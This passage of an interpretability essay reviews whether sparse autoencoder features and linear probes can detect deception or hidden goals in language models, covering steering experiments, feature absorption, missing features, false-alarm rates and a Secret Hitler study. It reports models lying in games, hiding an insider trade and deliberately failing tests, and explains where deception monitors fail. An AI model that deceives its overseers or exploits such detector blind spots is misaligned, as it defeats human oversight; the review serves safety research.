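A commenter found this too strong and worried about "the perfect being the enemy of the good". Even without a general theory of intentions, researchers can already detect some cases in which a model represents one thing as true and says another. One of the essay's two writers replied that they didn't disagree much. The writer conceded that the essay had possibly been overconfident and that deception might turn out to have a simple counterpart, but said people shouldn't plan on it.

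The same writer also noted that catching known falsehoods would miss some deception, because a model might tell users whatever they want to hear, whether or not it is true. The commenter accepted this but thought that such a model might still track the truth internally, even if the truth had little influence on its answers.

### Concepts as a first step

The most persuasive argument for looking at features is that goals are built out of concepts, even though a concept is not itself a motive. A model that plans to deceive someone has to represent what that person believes and what to hide from them, so finding those concepts is part of finding its goal. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* proposes studying the components of strategic deception separately, including the model's picture of the world, itself and the user, and its ability to pursue a goal over a long period.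 Some of these components might have features of their own even if deception does not.

Chalmers also treats features as a starting point. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of an AI system's attitudes over time, such as the goal of winning a chess game and the judgement that a certain move will probably win it. Sparse autoencoders could already produce a simpler record of which features are active at each token during ordinary conversations. Researchers would then have to identify the concepts among these features, work out how the model combines them into propositions, and find out what attitude it takes to each. Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system might evade even a finished thought log.

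Some kinds of deception don't require a model to have the relevant concepts. The loan model could have misled its monitor out of habit, and a model can flatter users without having the concept of sycophancy. But developers can address these kinds without looking inside the model, for example by measuring how often it flatters users and changing its training accordingly. Planned deception is harder to catch from behaviour, because a model that detects a test can behave well until the test is over. It is also the kind that most plausibly requires the model to represent what it is doing.

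If that is right, an inspector could learn more from an inactive feature than from an active one. The "biding time" feature can fire for any of the five reasons in the table, so its firing is weak evidence of a plot. But if a model couldn't plot without the concept, and the feature fired whenever the model used the concept, then an inactive feature would rule out a plot. The second condition is demanding, because the feature would have to respond to the model's own plans as reliably as it does to stories about revenge.

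## What steering a feature shows about its role

Steering was Anthropic's strongest evidence in 2024 that the deception, sycophancy and bias features affect its model's behaviour, because it tests what a feature does, not just which texts activate it.

Templeton and colleagues labeled the features using only example texts, then turned them up in conversations where they were inactive, so the experiments could easily have failed. For example, one feature fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and other transit infrastructure. When the team clamped it at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge, which it didn't do without the clamping. The team called such results "compelling evidence" that their labels match how the model uses the features.

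In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The model mentioned the bridge in conversations on almost any subject.

### How clamping changes an activation

Because the team kept the autoencoder's leftover error, clamping changes an activation only through the chosen feature. If they clamp feature *i* at a strength *c*, the new activation is

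$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\left(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place, which means that even a mediocre autoencoder can steer a model without wrecking it.

For example, if a feature's highest observed strength is 8, clamping it at five times that maximum sets it to 40. This adds 40 units of the feature's direction on a token where it was inactive, and 37 on a token where it was already at 3.

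The clamp applies to every token in both the user's question and Claude's answer. In ordinary text, a typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, but steering holds the feature at five times the highest activation the researchers had seen, even on commas.

### What a steered answer proves

A successful steering experiment shows that pushing the activations along a feature's direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes about this way. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline makes the heart race, but a patient whose heart is racing may have a fever instead.

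The steering strengths make this a serious worry. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values of up to ten times a feature's maximum activation, in either direction. They suspected that high values were needed because a feature normally fires together with several related ones and has to be much stronger to have the same effect alone. If they are right, the high strengths are fairly harmless.

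But high strengths could also change the output because feature directions overlap. Suppose the feature in the example has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with some unrelated feature. At its natural maximum of 8, it adds 0.8 along the unrelated direction, which probably has little effect. Clamping it at 40 adds 4. If the unrelated feature's maximum is also 8, that is half the maximum for a concept nobody meant to change. At a hundred times the natural maximum, it adds 80, and many other directions are affected in the same way. This may partly explain why extreme values produced nonsense.

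Negative strengths are also outside normal operation, because the encoder never outputs a value below zero. When the team clamped the code-error feature at a negative strength and made one small change to the prompt, Claude rewrote a faulty program correctly. The team acknowledged that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

Setting a feature to zero is a better test of its ordinary role because it removes only activation that was already present. The team did this on the prompt about Kobe Bryant but reports no such test for the deception features.

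Steering is even harder to interpret as evidence of a goal. A model that pursues a goal should stop once it has achieved it, but a clamped feature can't switch off. The sycophantic praise feature was as strong while Claude read the user's question as when it called the user an unmatched genius, and it would have stayed that strong whether or not the user was pleased. Claude may have been trying to please the user, or it may have continued the conversation as if it were a scene at an emperor's court.

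### Seven cases against a simpler method

The directions the team built by subtracting activations are called steering vectors when researchers add them to a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues compared steering vectors with features on seven concepts. For each concept, they had already steered successfully with a feature and could find that feature with one or two examples. For the steering vector, they used the activation at the last token of each example and adjusted the strength by hand, raising it when it had no effect and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

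For gender bias and agreement, the steering vectors worked about as well as the features. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the features worked.

The team compared the two methods only on cases where steering with a feature had succeeded, so a steering vector could at best match the feature. The researchers also judged the outputs by eye and did not search systematically for the best steering strength. The small number of examples also put steering vectors at a disadvantage, because two prompts usually differ in wording as well as in the intended concept, and subtraction keeps all the differences.

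The team acknowledged most of this. They wrote that steering vectors might do as well as features or better with more examples, and they left a rigorous comparison to later work.

### Side effects in the October 2024 study

In a study from October 2024, Anthropic measured the effects of steering with test scores instead of single conversations. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at factors from −20 to 20. It measured ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. It measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and a set of questions about abortion and immigration.

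Claude's ability held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 for all 29 features, and fell sharply outside that range. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the gender bias awareness feature at factor 12 made Claude respond to the unfinished sentence about a nurse with remarks about men in elementary teaching. If these factors are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in the May paper, several of the best-known demonstrations, including the bridge feature, used factors outside the −5 to 5 range.

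With steering factors between −5 and 5, some features had effects that closely matched their labels. Moving the factor for a pro-life feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points. This is much better evidence than a single reply about stopping to smell the roses, because the effect appeared across a set of questions.

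Other labels were poor predictors of how a feature would change Claude's answers. The pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers, by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9.

Steering with the gender bias awareness feature raised the gender bias score by 10%, although the feature's name might suggest the opposite effect. Anthropic thought Claude might have focused on gender so much that its answers scored as biased. Steering with the same feature also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

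Anthropic concluded that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should match its effect on the output. So turning down a deception feature might make a model more honest, or it might make the model talk less about deception while misleading people as often as before.

Written instructions also cause spillover between topics. When Durmus and colleagues instructed Claude to hold different views on abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from about 13% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from about 16% to 51%. So the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers may reflect an association that Claude learned between the two opinions, rather than a fault in the autoencoder. Oddly, Claude gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion strongly than when told to oppose it generally.

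In the most encouraging result, turning up either a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on the test, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not.

Later work has found that steering can considerably worsen a model's performance. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more often. The model also refused harmless requests more often and scored lower on factual recall and reasoning. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that selects features automatically. They found that steering substantially reduced performance even when it produced the intended behaviour.

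In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé point out that researchers still rarely test whether steering changes only the intended property. They are especially concerned about behaviours close to the target. For a deception feature, these might include tact, fiction and keeping a user's secrets.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the kind of comparison that Casper had called for, using two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They steered each model at two layers, using 500 concepts per layer sampled from a public list of feature labels. For each concept, they gave the model ten everyday instructions and tried to steer its answers to include the concept.

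Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{q}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

Here *c* is the grade for the concept, *q* for the instruction and *f* for fluency. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any grade makes the score zero. A model that is asked for a recipe and instead writes fluently about a bridge therefore scores zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

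| Method | What it does | Average score (0–2) | Wins against features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations, as in Anthropic's comparison | 0.239 | 58.7% |
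| Sparse autoencoder | Steers with the feature that has the matching label | 0.165 | – |
| Linear probe | Steers with the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 43.0% |

When prompting steers a model better than a feature does, that counts little against features as a way to read the model. Telling a model to mention baseball works very well, but it reveals nothing about the model's internals.

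Difference in means had mostly failed in Anthropic's seven cases, but it beat the features more often than not when Wu and colleagues gave it 144 examples per concept instead of one or two. This supports Anthropic's guess that more examples would help. However, its margin over the features was small compared with the gap between both methods and prompting.

The features' low score could mean they have little effect on the model, or that they have effects their labels don't describe. Wu and colleagues thought poor labels were at least part of the problem, because the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They also tried using the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, but this made steering slightly worse, with an average score of 0.157.

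### Choosing features by what they do

A feature can be good at recognising a concept but bad at producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two abilities separately, using the next tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes. The feature's input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which it activates, and its output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature.

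Features with high output scores steered much better than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept. An inspector who searches for a deception feature by reading the examples that activate each feature most strongly could easily choose an ineffective one.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut *AxBench* by choosing features and labels more carefully. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where people tag their own posts by topic. They checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, excluded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped these features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, as Anthropic had done with Claude.

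With tags from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. They scored almost as high as prompting when graded on the concept alone. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped 100 random features, using the features' public labels, and these did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing better features and labels, not from clamping.

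Dropping the requirement that a feature affect the output made steering only slightly worse, which surprised the researchers. The remaining features had been chosen only for firing on the right posts, yet most still brought the right topic into the model's answers. This result is encouraging for Anthropic's approach but slightly at odds with the low value of input scores. However, the two studies measure recognition differently, and predicting human tags across a large collection of posts is a more demanding test than matching a list of tokens.

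These were also the best matches for topics such as baseball. They provide little evidence about a typical feature, and it would be hard to repeat the exercise for deception, because people don't tag their own posts as deceptive.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it unattractive in a commercial product. They still value it in research as a way to check that a feature's label doesn't just reflect the particular texts used to choose it.

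More than one feature can steer the same behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, perhaps because the autoencoder has split one concept into several features. If deception is split in this way, an inspector could switch off the best-known deception feature and leave others active that have the same effect.

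*REINS* (2026), a study of refusals, includes experiments that steer with randomly chosen features, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. This control would have helped in 2024, but Templeton and colleagues report none for their steered conversations. It hardly matters for some of these, since a random feature would be very unlikely to make Claude call someone an unmatched genius. It matters more when Claude allocates one byte too few in a C program, because a random feature might well cause that error.

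## Missing features and comparison with simpler detectors

An inspector checking a model for deception would mostly watch its features, not steer them. An inactive deception feature is reassuring only if the autoencoder has a feature for that kind of deception and that feature activates whenever the deception occurs. Researchers have tested both conditions on simpler concepts, such as London boroughs and words that begin with S, and neither holds reliably.

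### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. This percentage measures how much an autoencoder reduces squared error compared with guessing the average activation every time, so 100% would be a perfect reconstruction. Up to 35% of the variance therefore remained in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes.

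The percentage of variance an autoencoder explains doesn't show which concepts it misses. A concept that appears on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the total variance, so an autoencoder could miss it and score nearly the same.

Larger autoencoders helped less than their sizes suggest. About 2% of the features in the smallest one were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share rose to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many that fired. A few of the dead features may just be very rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably not fire in a sample of this size.

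The team also checked how often a familiar concept has its own feature. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count, but one that said "especially" Feynman was barely specific enough.

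Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, and for many areas it can name dozens of streets. Yet in the largest autoencoder, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. In each autoencoder, a concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below

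$$\frac{1}{\text{number of working features}}$$

With about 12 million working features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion working features.

An inspector cares most about narrow kinds of deception, such as an AI failing a test on purpose so that its developers will release it. In 2024 that was presumably a much rarer topic than deception in general, and the autoencoders were not trained on the assistant conversations in which a model might do it, so they may have no feature for it. This is only a guess, because the rule that rarer concepts are less likely to have features comes from one-word names of things like cities and vegetables.

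A combination of other features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for exams, pretence and AI might together represent a model deliberately failing a test. But an inspector would have to notice the combination, and the same three features would also fire on a news article about such behaviour.

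The team thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features.

### How 98.2% can be a poor score

Gao and colleagues had much less trouble with dead features, which made up only 7% of the features in their largest GPT-4 autoencoder. They initialized the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's and added a loss term that used dead features to model whatever the others had failed to reconstruct. Without any such measures, up to 90% of the features died.

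They then tested how well GPT-4 runs on the reconstruction. They replaced the activation at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's version, ran the remaining layers, and measured the language-modelling loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. One common way to score the result is to compare it with the loss when the activation is set to zero:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

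The autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Both figures describe the same loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model has a loss of 2 and that zeroing the activation raises it to 12. A fidelity of 98.2% then means that the loss with the autoencoder is 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is tiny compared with 10, but language models improve slowly as their developers spend more on training, so a difference of 0.18 can separate a leading model from a much weaker one.

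Zeroing the activation five sixths of the way through a network destroys most of what the model has computed about the text, so it sets a very low baseline for comparison. Gao and colleagues make the same criticism and give the 98.2% only in a footnote, "for completeness".

A model trained with a tenth of the computation would still write fluent English, but it would presumably lack rarer knowledge and harder reasoning. A plan to deceive a developer seems more likely to depend on those than on grammar.

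A larger autoencoder would recover some of the loss. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and OpenAI thought that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features. But Gao and colleagues predicted the reconstruction error much better when they assumed that part of it would remain however large the autoencoder was. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that an autoencoder can't express as a short list of features.

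All this limits what an inspector can learn from silence. Suppose the chance that a model is hiding a plot is 10%, and that the autoencoder has a suitable feature for 60% of possible plots, the same share as for the London boroughs. Suppose also that such a feature never misses a plot or fires without one. If every deception feature is silent, the chance of a plot falls only to about 4%:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9\times1}\approx0.04$$

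That is some reassurance, but it depends on features that never miss.

### Features that fail to fire

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether features miss examples of the concept they appear to represent. They chose a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They mostly used Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, and autoencoders that Google had released for it.

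Feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most of the S words the researchers tried, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which is for the word "short", fires instead. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe easily detects the S.

The direction of feature 1085 points slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as that of feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. When the researchers set it to zero, the model became much less inclined to give S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the "starts with S" part removed from the feature's direction, which showed that the specific feature had absorbed the general one.

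The sparsity penalty causes this, just as it would favour a single feature for "French legal text" over separate features for the language and the subject. "Short" always starts with S, so the merged feature is never wrong and the general feature can stay off. The TopK design used on GPT-4 has no sparsity penalty, but it also favours merging because combining the two concepts frees one of the *k* slots for active features.

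Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with four made-up concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. They then changed the data so that one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, and the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders it tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. The sparsest autoencoders tended to have letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while letter features in the least sparse tended to miss few words but often fired on the wrong ones.

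Deception looks especially vulnerable to absorption, because nearly every lie is of some particular kind. If an autoencoder has a feature for faked test results, it can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving its general deception feature off in those cases. An inspector watching only the general feature would then miss the lie, and would have to know that the specific feature exists to watch it too. Chanin and colleagues didn't study Claude, but they warn that absorption matters most for people who need to track something fully, "such as bias or deceptive behavior".

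### Are features the right units?

Absorption would be easier to correct if there were a single right list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that autoencoders find one. They call a list canonical if it is unique and complete and its items can't be broken down further.

Researchers tested whether autoencoders miss features, using eight trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error, so they must have carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already had something similar, and adding them duplicated that information.

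Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first to see whether features can be broken down. It often split them into understandable parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts resembled features from smaller autoencoders.

A larger autoencoder adds concepts that a smaller one missed, but it also combines existing concepts. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that a canonical list of concepts exists. They advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

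That is sensible advice for a task with a known answer, but someone looking for a hidden motive has no known answer to guide their choice of autoencoder. One autoencoder might have a feature for treacherous turns, and a smaller one might describe the same activation with features for betrayal and patience. Whether an inspector saw a treacherous-turn feature fire would then depend on which autoencoder they used.

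A more basic worry is that features might reflect the text more than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that the method finds interpretable features even in networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing and has no goals, but it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so some of the patterns in its activations follow patterns in the text. If the texts that activate a feature share a clear theme, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the feature is part of the model's own reasoning.

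The objection is stronger against some features than others. A random network might well yield a feature for the word "bridge", but it is unlikely to yield one like Claude's addition feature.

### Features against linear probes

An imperfect list of features could still make a good detector. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, which researchers train directly on examples of what they want to detect.

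In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on raw activations. The task was to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

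On artificial prompts, the features did about as well as Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations, or perhaps slightly better. On human-written prompts, the raw activations did slightly better. The features had their best result on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or put into a computer encoding, where they scored 0.96 and the raw activations scored 0.90. The team got this result with an autoencoder trained mostly on biology text, so it isn't a fair guide to how well an off-the-shelf autoencoder would do.

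The researchers also trained a classifier on the error alone, which is the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild. To their surprise, it did about as well as the others. They suspected that shrinkage had left a little of each feature in the error. Whatever the cause, someone who inspects only the features misses information that is enough to build a detector.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising grammatical sentences and identifying front-page headlines. They expected features to help most in difficult conditions, so they tested with very few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones.

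They imagined a researcher who has five ordinary classifiers and uses whichever does best on a validation set. They then added classifiers built on features to the set of options and checked whether the results improved. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. With few examples or unequal classes, adding feature classifiers made no meaningful difference on average. For wrong labels and unfamiliar test examples, where a validation set would mislead, they compared feature classifiers with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The feature classifiers did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar examples.

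In one failure, a single feature recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. Features can generalise across languages, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature does in Korean and Greek, but nobody could tell from the label "mentions of living rooms" that this one would not.

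Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic's results had been more favourable. Their feature classifiers at first won on only 2.2% of datasets. When they followed Anthropic and used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share rose to 19.6%. But their classifier for raw activations still used only the last token. Once it also combined information from the whole prompt, the features' share fell to 8.7%.

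*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished when they found a stronger method to compare with. They write that this was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win!"

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also published negative results. They wanted to detect harmful requests from users in new kinds of prompt. This task is closer to reading a motive than most, because the subject of a prompt doesn't determine whether the request is harmful. In some of their harmless examples, the user only asked the model to count the words in a harmful-looking text or repeat it in capitals.

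A linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single features did much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples well. Classifiers that combined about 20 features handled the familiar prompts well but were clearly worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, thinking a classifier based on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

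They wondered whether the autoencoders had failed because, like Anthropic's, they had been trained on too little chat. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. This lowered AUC by about 0.002 or less on familiar prompts, but by between 0.04 and 0.05 on new ones. The autoencoder had lost some of the information that identifies harmful intent. Because the loss mainly affects results on new prompts, it is a problem for an inspector who expects a model's worst behaviour to appear in unfamiliar situations.

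Smith and colleagues weren't sure what had gone wrong. Perhaps "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts, or perhaps it is and the autoencoder had missed some of them. They found the results "disheartening", but wouldn't have changed their plans because of these results alone. Other researchers had found similar problems with steering and with removing knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had just found that linear probes beat features at detecting deceptive behaviour, so the team decided to make basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, and were encouraged by a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that seemed to reduce absorption considerably.

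Marks, whose 2024 work Casper had praised, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly might not help classifiers on new prompts, because nobody has shown that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. On this view, the experiment tested that assumption more than it tested the autoencoder.

A commenter noted that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A linear probe would learn the labellers' concept, but predicting the model's behaviour requires the model's own. The commenter suggested comparing how well features and probes predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse.

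This is the best reply for anyone interested in motives, but it doesn't make the features reliable detectors. An inspector who can't say how the model's concept differs from the label won't know what an alarm means. One of the researchers behind the DeepMind results answered that they would have been content if the features had performed nearly as well as the simpler detectors. A large gap suggested to them that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't a real concept for the model.

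### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that does well in these comparisons could be a poor alarm, because deception is presumably rare. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer once in 10,000 times. A detector catches 90% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In a million answers, the numbers would be:

| | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 90 |
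| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{10{,}089}\approx0.9\%$$

so fewer than one alarm in 100 points to a deceptive answer. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 11,000.

AUC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare deception is. If deception is rare enough, a detector can have an AUC close to 1 and still be wrong nearly every time it flags deception.

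A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Bricken and colleagues hoped to combine classifiers with other safeguards for much the same reason. But a feature and a linear probe that read the same layer would probably make many of the same mistakes, and both might flag an honest answer about a famous fraud.

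Counting alarms could also be useful even if most are false. If a new version of the model deceived people ten times as often, the total would rise from 10,089 to about 10,890, a far larger increase than chance would explain. But a small rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1% to 1.08%, would have the same effect, and a new version might raise that rate just by discussing fraud more often.

### Searching for the unexpected

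A search for leads can tolerate errors that would make an alarm useless. If a researcher looks at 20 features and one reveals a problem that a person can then confirm, the other 19 have only taken some time. In the same studies, the autoencoders did best at this kind of search.

Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to be for question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could score well by detecting the punctuation. They corrected the data, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw through a feature for academic formatting instructions, which their classifier had learned to treat as a sign of a harmless request.

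Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. They had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. On the sentences this relabeling changed, the single feature was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

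However, ordinary methods found many of the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that a linear probe also picked out the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a feature for punctuation led them to notice that AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop. They could also have learned this by running a probe on a large collection of text and reading the passages that activated it most. Marks mentions that, in an exercise where researchers had to find a model's hidden flaw, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using features.

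These discoveries were also about datasets, and anyone could have seen the question marks by reading the prompts. A hidden motive would be a fact about the model, so there would be no list of sentences to check it against.

Marks places only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He hopes for more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. In one of his examples, a model might be telling people either what it believes or what they already think is right. As long as both habits produce the same answers, no labelled dataset can train a probe to separate them. Features might still separate them, if a researcher could recognise which features belonged to which habit and remove the unwanted ones.

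Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up much in practice. They thought anyone willing to put that much work into interpretability could put it into creating the missing examples instead.

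## Tests on models that lie or were given a hidden goal

If a prompt tells a model that it is the villain in a game and the model denies it, researchers know it is lying and can look at which features were active as it did so. They can check for a goal in the same way if they trained the model to have it. Templeton and colleagues tried something like this once, when Claude claimed to have forgotten a word. Since 2025, other researchers have tried it on a larger scale.

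### Deception features during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret loyalties. The model plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. The researchers wrote the first five rounds and gave the model the transcript at round six, when two players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but include a note that nobody enforces this. All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 games.

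The researchers then used autoencoders released by Google to examine Gemma 2, checking features whose automatic labels mention deception or something similar. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. But the game itself is about secret roles, and the paper includes no comparison with an honest player, so the feature may have been responding to the game rather than to the lying.

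The same features mostly did not activate on examples from an older experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hides an insider trade from its manager. Gemma was only reading about someone else's lie in these examples, so the features' failure was not limited to the model's own lies. This suggests that their labels were poor or too narrow.

The team steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game about snails and slugs, where the model was the leader of the slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and scheming, one at a time, from fully suppressed to fully on, and the model kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

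There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have. Similarly, Anthropic found in 2024 that turning up a feature for secrecy made Claude plan a lie. So a feature can be enough to produce a lie even if the model can also lie without it.

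DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that either the labels are inadequate or strategic lying comes from computations spread too widely for single features to capture. They rightly call the results preliminary, because they had no budget for computing, ran 2 to 30 games per model, and lost some records when a website closed. The prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies weren't spontaneous.

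They got better results with unlabelled features. They gave Llama 149 prompts with a chance to trade on inside information, and the features formed visibly different patterns when it traded and when it refused. But in a smaller Llama model with labelled features, the ones that best separated trading from refusing were for things like quantity fields in structured data and code for executing trades. A model would need those to place even a legal order, so they don't necessarily distinguish lying from honesty.

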